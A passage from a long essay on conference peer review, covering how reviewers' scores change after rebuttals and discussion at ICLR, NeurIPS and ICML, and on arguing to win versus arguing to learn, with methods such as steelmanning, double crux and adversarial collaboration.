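When ICLR's reviewers change a rating, they nearly always raise it, which is odd. By conservation of expected evidence, a reviewer who updates correctly can't expect a reply to raise her rating on average, because she should already have allowed for that. Yet the average rating rose from 4.78 to 5.15 in 2025. If good replies raise 23% of the ratings by 1.7 points, the others should fall by about half a point each to balance them. ICLR's scale has no half points, so most of those falls would not show. But some reviewers must have hesitated between a 3 and a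 5, and a disappointing reply should have brought them down to a 3. Hardly any reviewers lowered their ratings.

Part of the rise may come from real improvements to the papers, because authors often run new experiments during the discussion. Reviewers may also raise their scores after a good reply but leave them unchanged after a poor one.

### Which replies went with a higher score

Kargaran and colleagues had a language model label the strengths, the weaknesses and the authors' replies in a sample of 4,000 papers. They then used a regression to see which features were associated with a change of rating. The best predictors were the reviewer's own first rating and the average of the other reviewers' ratings. Reviewers who had first given a low rating to a paper that the others liked were the most likely to raise it. The content of the reply mattered less. Replies that backed a clarification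 with evidence were associated with higher ratings, and vague or evasive replies with unchanged ratings.

Gao and colleagues had found something similar at ACL. Authors whose reviewers raised their scores wrote longer replies than authors whose reviewers lowered them, and more often pointed to specific lines and tables in the paper. Weak replies tended to be polite, admit the fault and promise a vague improvement.

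Authors should probably send evidence, but these are only correlations. Authors can send good evidence only if they have it, and those with sound papers have it more often. In Kargaran and colleagues' regression, bare statements of agreement or disagreement were associated with higher ratings almost as strongly as evidence was, and it is hard to believe that those statements persuaded anybody. Both estimates also varied a good deal from one run of the analysis to the next.

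Authors also try harder when they think their paper will be accepted. At NeurIPS in 2021, two committees assessed some of the papers, and the organisers asked authors to answer each committee independently. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report that some authors said they would write a detailed reply only to the committee that gave the higher scores. In a comparison of long and short replies, some of the good opinion reviewers already had would therefore look like an effect of the long replies.

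Louis, Vanleke and colleagues (2026), in *Rebuttals Move Peer-Review Scores, but Initial-Review Structure Bounds the Movement*, tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's initial opinion from the effect of the exchange that followed. They removed the scores from ICLR reviews and had a language model guess each score from the text. Reviewers later raised their scores 8% of the time when the text sounded less favourable than the actual score, and 32% of the time when it sounded more favourable. So some reviewers who raised their scores may only have been bringing them into line with an opinion they already held.

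Louis and colleagues also measured how well one could predict the changes. Given one review whose score changed and one whose score didn't, a model using only the initial reviews identified the one that changed about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding information about how the exchange went raised this to 80%, so the exchange improved prediction less than the initial reviews did. Most of the reliable signals in the exchange were signs that a reply had failed.

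### What reviewers move towards

Arbuzov and colleagues sorted the ratings by how far each one stood from the average of the paper's other ratings. For 2025, they found:

| First rating, compared with the others | Reviewer raised it | Reviewer lowered it |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2.5 points below | 51% | 0.6% |
| About 2 below | 43% | 0.5% |
| About 1 below | 40% | 0.8% |
| Level | 35% | 1.1% |
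| About 1 above | 22% | 1.6% |
| About 2 above | 10% | 2.7% |
| At least 2.5 above | 1.5% | 5.1% |

About three papers in ten had a single low rating, at least two points below all the others. Reviewers raised that rating in half of these cases. ICLR accepted 53% of the papers where they raised it and 19% of those where they didn't.

Reviewers could produce part of this pattern even if they didn't care what their colleagues thought. A rating far below three others is more likely than most to rest on a misreading, so a good reply from the author should correct it more often. But a rating far above three others is just as likely to rest on a misreading, and reviewers lowered those only one time in twenty. Authors have good reason to point out what a harsh reviewer missed, but no reason to do the same for a generous one, so the discussion may mainly correct ratings that are too low.

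Whatever the reason, the reviewers end up agreeing more. One measure of agreement is the correlation between two reviews of the same paper. At 1 the two reviewers always agree about how a paper compares with the rest, and at 0 one review tells you nothing about the other. It depends on two variances (a variance is the average squared distance from the mean):

$$r = \frac{B}{B + W}$$

Here B is the variance in ratings between papers, and W is the variance in ratings among reviewers of the same paper. In 2025, B was 0.37 and W was 2.12 before the discussion, so the correlation was 0.15. Afterwards B was 0.90 and W was 1.81, so the correlation was 0.33.

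Most of the increase came from B. Kargaran and colleagues found that the average gap between two reviewers' ratings of the same paper shrank by only about 9%. But the ratings of different papers moved further apart, because the ratings that rose were mostly on papers that ICLR went on to accept. The records don't show whether the higher ratings led to the acceptances or reviewers saw an acceptance coming and adjusted their ratings to match it.

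### Agreement without new information

If reviewers learned something about the papers during the discussion, more agreement should mean better decisions. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated what would happen if the reviewers had learned nothing.

They assumed that each paper has a quality *s*, and that a reviewer sees *s* plus a random error and records the sum on ICLR's scale. They chose the size of the errors so that the simulated reviewers disagreed as much as the real ones had in their first ratings. For 2025, the variance of the errors had to be about five times the variance of quality. They generated 40,000 papers with first ratings and repeated this twenty times.

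They then changed each simulated rating by picking at random a real review that had started at the same rating and at a similar distance from the other reviewers' ratings, and copying its final rating. A simulated 3 far below the other ratings therefore rose as often as a real one. But the paper's quality had no influence on the change, so the simulated changes did not reflect anything learned from a rebuttal.

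The correlation between two reviews rose from 0.15 to 0.26. Arbuzov and colleagues then selected the top 32% of papers by average rating, before and after the changes, and calculated what share of the selected papers were in the top 32% by quality. That share fell from 61.3% to 57.7%.

Other papers replaced about 21% of those selected. Of the papers removed, 49.5% had deserved their places, compared with 32.5% of their replacements. This 17-point difference on about a fifth of the list accounts for the 3.6-point fall in the share of selected papers that deserved their places. Of all the papers, 32% deserved a place, so the replacements were hardly better than a random draw.

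Suppose reviewers rate one paper 6, 6, 6 and 3, and another 6, 6, 5 and 5. The second paper is ahead, with an average of 5.5 to the first's 5.25. If the reviewer who gave the 3 raises it to a 6, the first paper's average becomes 6 and it moves ahead. The low rating was some evidence that the paper had a weakness, and the new average no longer reflects it.

Arbuzov and colleagues found that single low ratings were about as common among first ratings as ordinary random error would make them, so there is no need to assume a special class of harsh reviewers. If these ratings came mostly from unreasonable reviewers, it would be sensible to discount them.

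The simulation shows that reviewers can come to agree more while the selection gets worse. It can't show that this happened at ICLR, because Arbuzov and colleagues deliberately left new information out of it. Real reviewers read replies, some of which correct mistakes. The real correlation also rose further, to 0.33. Some of the extra agreement may come from reviewers responding to the same good reply, or from reviewers following one another or the area chair.

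In the model, a paper's "quality" also means only what its reviewers' judgements have in common. If most specialists underrate a new idea on first reading and a rebuttal changes their minds, that change cannot count as an improvement in the model.

### Two committees for the same papers

One way to test whether reviewers learn more about a paper by discussing it is to have two groups discuss it separately. The two groups' assessments should move closer together if the reviewers learn something true about the paper, but not if the members of each group only learn to agree among themselves.

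In a 2021 experiment, the NeurIPS organisers chose a tenth of the submissions at random and gave each of them two committees, each with its own reviewers and area chair. The committees didn't know that the paper was being reviewed twice. Beygelzimer and colleagues analysed the 882 papers still under review when the authors saw the first reports. The correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 before the authors' replies and the discussion, and 0.586 afterwards.

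Suppose that the whole rise in the correlation between two ICLR reviews, from 0.15 to 0.33, came from reviewers judging each paper more accurately. Averaging makes scores more reliable, so if two reviews correlate at *r*, the averages of two separate groups of four reviews correlate at 4*r*/(1 + 3*r*). The correlation between two ICLR committees would then have risen from 0.41 to 0.66, a gain of 0.25, compared with 0.011 at NeurIPS.

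The comparison isn't exact, because NeurIPS is a different conference and nobody has run two committees at ICLR. Also, for 50 of the NeurIPS papers, the authors commented only on the copy with the higher scores. This would tend to make the two committees disagree more, which might hide a modest gain from discussion but seems unlikely to hide a large one.

*A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar finding in medicine, by Michael Hofer and colleagues in 2000. Reviewers assessed the quality of medical care and discussed the cases in pairs. After the discussions, reviewers agreed more with their partners, but no more with members of other pairs.

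The NeurIPS committees recommended different decisions on 23% of the papers. If each had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have differed on 35%. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

After the decisions were out, the organisers showed the area chairs and their supervisors what the other committee had written about these disputed papers. In 48% of the responses, they said that the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they said that the other committee had been right. Where they saw a real disagreement, they sided with their own committee more than six times out of seven, although the organisers had assigned reviewers and chairs to the two committees at random. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that those who answered may have been the more careful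 ones, so this isn't a clean measure of stubbornness.

### Three randomised trials

At least three in four reviewers in Kargaran and colleagues' figures kept their rating, which could be read as stubbornness. One possible cause is what psychologists call anchoring, or starting from a first estimate and adjusting it too little. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) tested for it with 108 researchers, most of them doctoral students, in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*.

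All participants reviewed the same invented paper about a tool that flags untrustworthy products on shopping websites. Half saw a working animated graph of the main result, in which the tool raised a rating from 2.21 out of 5 to 2.63. The other half saw the graph stuck on its first frame, where the improvement was only 0.02. After the second group submitted their reviews, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, asked them to reload the page, and invited them to revise their scores. If they were anchored to their original scores, their revised scores should have stayed below those of the people who saw the working graph from the start.

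On a scale from 1 to 10, the average overall score was 5.5 with the frozen graph, 5.9 after the correction, and 6.0 among those who had seen the working graph all along. The remaining gap could easily be due to chance. Only 15 of the 54 people who saw the correction changed their overall score. Nine raised it by one point and six by two, which raised the group's average by 0.39 points, compared with an initial gap of 0.52. A group can therefore update by about the right amount even when 72% of its members keep the same score.

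The trial had so few participants that it could easily have missed a moderate amount of anchoring. Liu and colleagues also removed much of what might make a real reviewer resist changing a score. Nobody was to blame for the fault, so reviewers could change their scores without admitting that they had misjudged anything, and no colleague was watching. The trial suggests that giving a first score doesn't necessarily keep reviewers from changing it, but it can't rule out that wanting to have been right does.

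At the machine-learning conference ICML in 2020, Stelmakh and colleagues tested whether the reviewer who speaks first in a discussion sways the others. For 1,544 papers on which the reviewers disagreed, they randomly chose whether to ask the most or the least favourable reviewer to open the discussion. The requests worked: the openers' initial scores averaged 4.0 in the first group and 2.8 in the second, on a scale from 1 to 6. But the conference accepted 21% of the papers in the first group and 25% in the second. That difference could be chance, and it is the opposite of what we would expect if the first speaker swayed the others.

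In both groups, however, the spread of scores among a paper's reviewers shrank by about a fifth, while the average score hardly changed. The reviewers moved towards the middle of the opinions they had started with, rather than towards the opinion of whoever spoke first.

The largest trial, reported in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025), examined the quality of reviews. It used a system of several language models to comment on reviewers' drafts at ICLR 2025. The system flagged vague criticisms, questions that the submission already answered, and unprofessional remarks. About half of some 45,000 reviews were randomly chosen to be eligible for comments. The comments went only to the reviewer and the conference's organisers, and the reviewer could ignore them.

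Of the reviewers who got comments, 26.6% revised their review, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. The revised reviews were 80 words longer on average, and researchers who didn't know which version was which found them clearer and more informative. Reviewers who got comments also had longer discussions with the authors and were more likely to change their score after the rebuttal.

Thakkar and colleagues didn't measure whether the new scores were more accurate, but the result suggests one reason reviewers change their assessments so little. An objection like "the evaluation is weak" is hard for an author to answer. If the reviewer makes a specific objection, such as naming a missing comparison, she has said what would change her mind, and the author can run the comparison.

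### An argument or a colleague's score

Suppose our referee gives the reading study a 3 because the schools volunteered, and three colleagues give it a 6. When the reports come out, she sees their scores and three years of earlier test results from the author. She may raise her score because the test results answer her objection, or because she doesn't want to be the only one opposed to the paper. The change would look the same in the conference's data in either case.

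Her colleagues' scores are evidence too, and on the conciliatory view of disagreement she should let them affect her degree of belief. But, as in Barnett's team of five, the group does better if she reports her own judgement. Otherwise the area chair sees four people in favour of the paper, when three were and one had an objection that nobody has answered. And if the others gave a 6 because they had already seen the earlier test results, their scores add little to what she already knows from those results.

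Liu and colleagues describe an experiment by Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues in which 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing scores from fictitious reviewers. At ICLR, Kargaran and colleagues noticed that many changes, mostly increases, came within an hour of the reviews' release, when few authors can have written a reply. Some of those reviewers may have found a good argument in a colleague's report. *Additional Notes*, a later clarification by Gao, Eger and colleagues of their study, proposes an experiment to separate the influence of scores from that of arguments. One group of reviewers would see only their colleagues' scores and another only their comments, and the researchers would compare how each group changed its own scores.

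Conferences limit reviewers' influence on each other by asking for each score before the reviewer can see the others. In the ICLR model, with errors of the size estimated for 2025, one reviewer's score has a correlation of 0.41 with the paper's quality, and the average of four independent scores has a correlation of 0.66. If the other three reviewers had seen the first score and copied it, the average would be no more accurate than a single score. If all four score separately and then drift to the middle, as they did at ICML, the average is as accurate as before. The only loss is that the area chair no longer sees the disagreement, which might have prompted him to look again. At ICLR, low scores rise and high ones stay the same, so the average goes up.

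Reviewers' independent first scores help only if the area chair can still see them. Lu points out that OpenReview overwrites them for ICLR, while the system that handles EMNLP keeps both the first and final scores. With both, the area chair could compare the reviewers' independent opinions with their final ones and ask about any large change.

Writing down a score also commits a reviewer to a position, which they may then want to defend. Liu and colleagues' trial is somewhat reassuring about this, but only for people who had nothing to be embarrassed about.

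First scores are also getting less informative. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that the underlying correlation between two first reviews at ICLR, before rounding to the scale, fell from 0.27 in 2023 to 0.19 in 2027, as the number of reviewed papers grew from about 4,800 to 40,000. In their model of the 2027 conference, new reviewers would accept fewer than half of the papers accepted the first time. An area chair who ignored the discussion and relied on the first scores would therefore make many mistakes, so a rebuttal that clears up a real misreading helps him. To recognise one, he needs the reviewer to name the objection that the reply has answered. He can check a reason like "The scores at the two groups of schools followed the same trend before the programme", but he learns nothing new from "In view of the other reviews, I have raised my score".

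## Arguing to win and arguing to learn

A reviewer who reads a rebuttal to see whether it answers her objection can usually say what persuaded her, while one who reads it to prepare her next point will probably have less to report. Theorists of argument disagree about whether such combative reading is a bad habit or inherent in arguing.

### Is argument always a contest?

In *A Paradigm of Philosophy* (1983), the philosopher Janice Moulton criticised what she called the adversary method, the view that claims should be assessed by exposing them to the strongest opposition available. She thought that philosophers mistook aggression for ability and treated one way of reasoning as the only good one. She also thought they had misread Socrates as a debater out to refute people, when he wanted to shake their convictions enough for an inquiry to begin.

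*The Adversarial Method* (2013), a blog post on Moulton's paper, stresses that she objected mainly to using the method for everything. The method suits disputes between two real opponents, one of whom has to lose, but not someone who has to act under uncertainty, such as a referee who gives a paper's claim a probability of 0.43 and has no side to defend.

Trudy Govier, another philosopher, replied in 1999 that critics were confusing opposition with hostility. If I believe that the reading programme worked, I am committed to thinking that anyone who denies it is mistaken. Govier called this minimal adversariality, and it doesn't require insults, misrepresentation or refusing to listen. According to Freeman's (2002) review of her book, she thought that rejecting minimal adversariality would mean rejecting controversy, and critical reflection with it. In the later *Reflections on Minimal Adversariality*,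 Govier (2021) finds flaws in her own defence of the claim that all arguments involve such opposition.

Others think that argument is always somewhat adversarial. Casey (2020), in *Adversariality and Argumentation*, points out that we don't choose our beliefs directly, and that beliefs can be bad for us because they affect how we feel and what we do. A good argument therefore changes someone's mind without their consent, and the change may be unwelcome. If an author convinces a referee, for example, the referee has to admit to the editor that she was wrong. Casey concludes that even an argument that ends in agreement is adversarial.

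Scott Aikin argues that any reason for one claim is also a reason against its rivals, so anyone who gives reasons is taking part in a competition between positions. He adds that people who argue for cooperative argument must argue against the adversarial kind, and so refute themselves. Kiš (2025) replies that this objection works only if we must choose between the two styles. Katharina Stevens, for example, holds that a good arguer sometimes competes and sometimes cooperates, and needs the practical wisdom to tell which the situation calls for.

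Aikin seems right that claims compete. If it becomes more probable that extra teachers raised the scores at the volunteer schools, some other explanation has to become less probable. But the referee and the author can both revise their beliefs in the same direction, so people can discuss competing explanations without competing with each other.

The philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes argues that how adversarial an argument should be depends on how far the participants' interests already conflict. Scientists who share the aim of finding something out should mostly cooperate, partly by criticising one another. Where interests clash, pressure to be agreeable can hide the conflict and favour whoever has more power.

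Peer review involves both arguing to win and arguing to learn. The author and the referee should both want to know whether the programme works, but the author also wants a publication, which the referee can prevent. They can work out together what the test scores show. If the referee has misread the paper, though, the author should be able to complain forcefully, and an editor who expects everyone to be agreeable may make that harder.

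In 1995 the logicians Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe classified such exchanges by how they start and what they are for. A persuasion dialogue starts from a conflict of opinion, and each side tries to persuade the other using premises the other accepts. An inquiry starts from ignorance, and the participants work together to establish whether a claim is true. In a deliberation, people have to decide what to do. A rebuttal is a move in a persuasion dialogue, whether the programme worked is a matter for inquiry, and whether to publish is a matter for deliberation. One letter can belong to all three, so a referee may mistake the question "does this persuade me?" for "is this true?"

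### What trying to win does to the question

Fisher and colleagues, who compared lawyers with judges, also tested whether people's goal in an argument affects how they see the question. They first asked 61 people which topics would probably get them into a heated exchange. Another 130 people then rated their positions on the chosen topics, which included abortion and same-sex marriage, from 1 to 7. The researchers paired people who fell on opposite sides of the scale on at least three topics and gave each pair the topics they disagreed on most.

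Each pair had three four-minute conversations in a private online chat room. The researchers told some pairs that the exchange was highly competitive and that their task was to "outperform the other person". They told the rest that it was highly cooperative and that they should "learn as much as you can from the other person". *The Tribalism of Truth* (Fisher, Knobe and colleagues, 2018) describes some of these conversations. One competitive pair discussing abortion traded slogans about the law of the land and beating hearts. In a cooperative pair, a biologist granted that life in some sense begins with the first cell division, then explained why this didn't justify a ban.

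After each conversation, the participants privately rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that at least one side must be wrong because people take opposite views on the issue. The competitors averaged 4.24 and the cooperators 3.39, a moderate difference of half a standard deviation. A hundred other people, who rated the same topics without talking to anyone, averaged 4.44, about the same as the competitors. So competing had little effect, while cooperating made people less inclined to think that somebody had to be wrong.

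In three further experiments, people wrote essays for an opponent whom they expected to read them, and nobody actually talked:

| What participants did | Competitive | Cooperative | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talked to an opponent | 4.24 | 3.39 | 0.50 |
| Wrote for an opponent | 4.76 | 4.33 | 0.30 |
| Wrote, then said whether the issue has an objectively true answer | 5.33 | 4.85 | 0.32 |
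| Wrote, with a promise that their ratings were anonymous | 4.65 | 4.08 | 0.38 |

Politeness can't easily explain the gap, because the question about an objectively true answer didn't require anyone to call an opponent wrong. In the first essay experiment, the two groups were equally confident in their positions and wrote equally balanced essays. Taking the other side's perspective doesn't seem to be the cause either. People whom the researchers paid to answer questions as their opponent would averaged 4.48, compared with 4.47 for people who answered as themselves.

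Fisher and colleagues think that people adjust how they see the question to suit their goal. Someone who wants to learn from an opponent finds it easier to suppose there is some truth on both sides.

This is a problem for anyone who recommends arguing to learn as the way to truth, because updating assumes that there is a right answer. If a friendly discussion led a referee and an author to see their dispute as a matter of perspective, neither would have a reason to update. But these participants were discussing political and moral controversies, and many philosophers also doubt that such questions have one true answer. It is much harder to doubt that there is a true answer to whether a programme raised test scores.

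The instructions may matter too. The researchers asked people to learn from each other and, in the essay experiments, also to work towards mutual interests. Asking them to find out together which of them was right might have had a different effect. None of the experiments measured whether anybody's opinions became more accurate. A referee who wants to cooperate is safest stating the question so that it has a right answer.

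Fisher and colleagues also mention an unpublished study in which people tended to argue to learn in private and more to win in public. If that holds for reviewers, a conference that publishes its discussions, as ICLR does, may encourage them to argue to win, even though it hides their names. Arguing to win may sometimes be right. The researchers suggest in the 2018 article that a cooperative discussion with people who deny the scientific consensus on climate change could give an extreme position more standing than it deserves.

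### Persuading or agreeing in the classroom

Educational researchers have measured what people learn under each goal. In *Deliberation versus Dispute*, Felton, Garcia-Mila and Gilabert (2009) taught about a hundred twelve-year-olds near Tarragona, Spain, about energy and climate change over eight lessons. The pupils considered three dilemmas, such as which source of energy the city should invest in. Two groups spent fifteen minutes on each dilemma, with every pupil paired with a classmate who disagreed. One group had to convince their partners, and the other had to reach a consensus. A third group worked alone, listing the advantages and disadvantages of each option.

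Before the lessons, all three groups averaged below 2 out of 10 on a test of knowledge and on an essay proposing an energy plan. Afterwards they scored:

| Group | Knowledge | Quality of argument |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a consensus | 6.7 | 4.5 |
| Convince the partner | 5.3 | 2.9 |
| Work alone | 3.7 | 1.9 |

The consensus group argued significantly better than the persuaders. The difference in knowledge between the two groups could be due to chance, though only the consensus group did significantly better than the pupils who worked alone. In the essays, 22 of the 34 consensus pupils considered the limitations of their own proposal, compared with 12 of the 31 persuaders. The persuaders' conversations also contained about twice as many bare assertions, such as "I'm right and that's all".

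The persuaders, however, were told to maintain their position until the end. In one conversation that Felton and colleagues quote as a failure, both pupils end by saying they won't change their opinion, as instructed. The experiment therefore shows more about the effects of forbidding people to concede than about the effects of trying to persuade.

Pupils trying to reach agreement still raised objections. Garcia-Mila, Gilabert and colleagues (2013), in *The Effect of Argumentative Task Goal on the Quality of Argumentative Discourse*, analysed conversations that probably came from the same pupils, since the group sizes match. The consensus group did better on five of the six forms of argument that included a rebuttal.

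Studies of adults have found similar results. In *Arguing to Agree* (Felton, Crowell and Liu, 2015), people discussed capital punishment and then wrote essays defending their own opinions. Those who had sought consensus cited more claims that challenged their view, and did more to reconcile those claims with it. The experiment closest to a referee's work is *Arguing against confirmation bias* (Villarroel, Felton and Garcia-Mila, 2016), in which people received graphs that supported their view, challenged it or could support either side. After a discussion, those who had tried to persuade their partner were more likely to misinterpret the evidence.

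Ten-year-olds seem to be different. *The effects of discourse goals on written arguments in elementary school students* (Shi, 2024) compared classes in a Chinese primary school over four topics. On the third topic, 37% of the pupils who had tried to persuade refuted an opposing argument in their essays, compared with 13% of those who had sought agreement. The persuaders based 28% of their points on evidence the teacher had supplied, compared with 12% for the others. The pupils who sought agreement were more likely to mention an opposing argument and then dismiss it. Only three classes tried to persuade and two sought agreement, so differences between classes may explain part of these results. But Shi suspects that pupils who wanted to agree did so quickly and never examined the hard objections.

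Adults could do that too, and the ICML reviewers whose scores drifted towards the middle may have. Consensus was a sensible goal for the Spanish pupils because they were choosing a policy, and one pair who disagreed about nuclear and fossil power could settle on wind. But the referee and the author can't agree that the programme half worked just because that would suit them both.

A better goal for them may be to understand each other's reasons. In *Dialogue vs. Debate*, a conference poster, Wald, Apalkova and colleagues (2021) report that people told to understand the other person's opinion made better decisions than those told to convince, because they shared more information. That fits the referee's situation, since the author knows things about his data that she doesn't.

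### Overrating one's own case

People who argue to win also need to know how good their arguments are, and they tend not to. Fisher and Keil, in *The Illusion of Argument Justification*, asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how well they could justify their positions on twenty controversial topics. The participants then wrote the best arguments they could on four of them and rated themselves again. The average rating fell from 4.40 to 3.72.

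Even the lower ratings were too generous, since independent judges gave a sample of the arguments 3.31 and the writers gave them 4.03. People who cared more about the topics were more confident, both before writing (a correlation of 0.45) and after (0.38), but how much they cared had no clear relation to the judges' ratings. So a referee who feels strongly about volunteer schools may be sure of her objection without it being any better than other people's.

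Fisher and Keil then tried to correct this. Asking people to list pros and cons didn't help, and neither did having them first write about a time when careful reasoning had served them well. Having them write a full argument for the opposite side before rating their own partly worked. People still overrated themselves by about as much as before, but those who cared most were no longer clearly more confident than the rest.

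### Three methods for the referee

Several methods can help people argue to learn, and a referee can use them without being friendly or neutral. One is to state the other person's view to his satisfaction before criticising it, as the mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport recommended in 1960. The referee might write, "You claim that the programme raised scores in every school that joined." The author replies that he claims this only for schools that ran the programme for a full year. The referee corrects her summary, the author accepts it, and she drops an objection about schools that gave up after a month. NeurIPS uses part of this method in its review form, which asks for a summary that the authors should generally agree with.

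The author's approval of the referee's restatement matters because the referee can't easily tell whether she has understood him. Fisher and Keil found that people also overrated how well they could justify the view they opposed. Their ratings fell from 3.78 to 3.06 after they tried to justify it. This gives some reason to think that restating a view might help, but nobody seems to have tested whether it makes a reviewer's verdict more accurate.

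Strengthening the opposing case, often called steelmanning, goes further. The referee looks for the best argument for the author's claim, even if he hasn't made it. His three years of earlier scores are one answer to her worry that keen schools were improving anyway. A better answer would compare schools that joined at once with schools that volunteered but had to wait a year, since both groups were keen. If his data include such schools, she can ask for that comparison. If the programme still looks effective, her objection about volunteers is answered, and if it doesn't, her objection becomes much stronger.

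In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the death penalty experiment with two new instructions. The bias disappeared when participants were told to ask at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite, but not when they were told to be objective and unbiased. Asking that question is Galef's test, and it worked even though the participants wrote no argument for the other side. Fisher and Keil's experiment gives some support to writing one. Some debaters came to believe the side they had drawn by lot, so a referee who writes the author's case may also drift towards it, which would partly offset her drift the other way.

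A referee who uses this method can become so interested in the stronger argument that she recommends a paper that doesn't contain it. She should let that argument affect her belief in the claim, but still tell the editor what the paper itself shows.

The third method, double crux, comes from the Center for Applied Rationality, the organisation that Galef co-founded. A crux is a claim that would change your mind about the main question if you changed your mind about it. A double crux is one that would do this for both sides. In the referee's case, the search could go like this:

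1. They agree on a precise question: did the programme raise scores at the schools that joined?
2. The referee asks herself what would make her say yes. She suspects the extra teachers, so she would be convinced if scores also rose at schools that joined without hiring one.
3. The author asks himself what would make him say no. He decides that he would give up his claim if scores rose only at the schools that hired.
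4. They notice that one fact would settle both, and they look up the staffing records.

If they find no such fact, each explains why the other's crux wouldn't move them, and they try again with whatever this reveals.

Bayes' rule shows what makes a claim a crux. Suppose the referee's degree of belief that the programme worked is 0.2 and the author's is 0.8. Scores at the schools that didn't hire had a 90% chance of rising if the programme worked and a 10% chance if it didn't. A rise has a likelihood ratio of 9, which raises her belief to 0.69 and his to 0.97. No rise lowers hers to 0.03 and his to 0.31. Either result puts them on the same side of 0.5. The earlier test scores, with a ratio of 3, would have left them on opposite sides. With these starting points, a double crux needs a ratio above 4 for one result and below 1/4 for the other.

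Many opinions don't have a crux, because they rest on several reasons and people would still hold them if any one reason failed. People can also name a crux and then find an excuse when it goes against them, as Tetlock's forecasters did, so it helps to write the crux down first. The evidence for double crux is mostly the experience of people who have practised it, and there seems to be no published trial. The ICLR experiment gives some indirect support, since reviewers who received comments on vague criticisms were more likely to change their scores later.

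Double crux is also riskier for the author than for the referee. When he says what would make him abandon his claim, he gives her a reason to reject the paper if the records go against him, while she risks little more than embarrassment. An editor could make this fairer by asking both of them to name their cruxes before either sees the other's answer. The author may still name something he already knows will come out in his favour. The referee should therefore trust a crux more when neither of them has seen the records, which may mean collecting new data together.

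## Working with an opponent on a shared test

The referee and the reading study's author could collect such data by designing a study together. Suppose a school district wants the programme in forty more schools but can start only twenty this year. They persuade the district to pick the twenty at random and to hire no extra teachers anywhere. Before the year begins, they write down their predictions. She expects the two groups' scores to stay level, and he expects the schools with the programme to pull ahead. Each also says what they would conclude if they were wrong. A colleague whom both trust collects the scores and settles any disputes about method, and all three sign the paper that reports the result.

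Psychologists call this an adversarial collaboration, and the trusted colleague its arbiter. The term comes from Daniel Kahneman, who offered the method as a replacement for the usual exchange of critique, reply and rejoinder. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, he calls those exchanges "angry science". He says critics usually attack the weakest argument in a caricature of the other position, and hardly anybody concedes a point.

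### Fifteen extra points of IQ

Some forty years before the lecture, Kahneman and his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, ran experiments on apparent motion, the movement people see when still images follow one another. Most of the experiments worked, but the two disagreed about the role of attention. They had nine months before a conference, so Kahneman proposed to settle the question by experiment. He would design a study that he thought Treisman's theory couldn't explain, and get her to agree that the result he expected would contradict it. The result would come out as he predicted, and within minutes Treisman would find a plausible reason why it fitted her theory after all.

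This happened several times, until she lost patience and designed a test of his theory. He accepted the test, but when the result favored her, he explained that away too. Kahneman calls this the "15 IQ point benefit" because each of them seemed to become that much cleverer on seeing an unwelcome result.

He thinks the cause is the direction in which people reason. Before a test, they reason forward from the theory to what it implies. Reaching the opponent's predicted result would require an extra assumption that is hard to find, so they concede provisionally. Once they know the result, they can work backward from it and find the assumption much more easily.

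Explaining away a failed prediction is sometimes legitimate, because a theory can have implications that its owner has overlooked. Suppose a psychologist is 80% confident in her theory, and agrees beforehand that a certain result has a 10% chance if she is right and an 80% chance if her rival is right. If the result occurs, her confidence should fall to 33%. She then thinks of an extra assumption under which her theory would have made the result 80% likely. If she treats the assumption as something she had always held, the result is equally likely under both theories and she stays at 80%. But beforehand, the assumption was only one of several she might have added to her theory. If it deserved a 25% probability then, her theory gave the result a probability of 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.275, and she should end up about 58% confident. The difficulty is that she has to estimate how plausible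 the assumption was before the result, when it now seems obvious.

Neither Kahneman nor Treisman changed their mind, and it took them eight more years to publish their joint experiments. Kahneman concluded that, to a good approximation, people don't change their minds about anything that matters, himself included. A chapter of his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* relied on studies of behavioural priming, such as one in which people led to think about old age walked more slowly afterwards. He publicly retracted the chapter after replications largely discredited that research, but he couldn't name one important opinion that he changed as a result.

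This is more pessimistic than the evidence on scientists in general, since the psychologists McDiarmid studied changed their beliefs substantially after replications. But they were judging whether a particular effect was real, and Kahneman changed his mind about that too. He kept his general view of how the mind works, which rested on more than those studies. He says it also reflects tastes in theories and methods that he had formed by his early twenties.

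### A protocol that expects the first study to settle nothing

Kahneman later disagreed with the psychologist Ralph Hertwig about a well-known puzzle. Participants read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most of them judge that she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This is a mistake because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had explained this mistake, called the conjunction effect, by saying people judge how much Linda resembles a typical member of each group. Hertwig thought the mistake would disappear if people estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fit each description. When it didn't, he blamed the word "and", since someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party invites people who are one or the other.

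The two men chose Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, published their results along with a protocol for others to follow:

1. Anyone tempted to write a critique should consider proposing joint research instead. If the disagreement is deep, the two sides ask a trusted colleague to be the arbiter.
2. They agree on a first study. Each side looks for results that would change its mind at least to some extent, and says how it would interpret results that went against it. The arbiter records all this.
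3. If they disagree about unpublished data, the first study includes a replication that both accept.
4. They accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side may then propose one more experiment.
5. They agree in advance to publish an article together. If they still disagree, each side writes its own discussion, at a length fixed beforehand.
6. The arbiter controls the data, and may publish with only one side if the other stops cooperating.
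7. They work quickly and to deadlines, because delay breeds discord.
8. The arbiter has the casting vote on where to publish, and warns editors that demands for major revisions could cause impossible problems.

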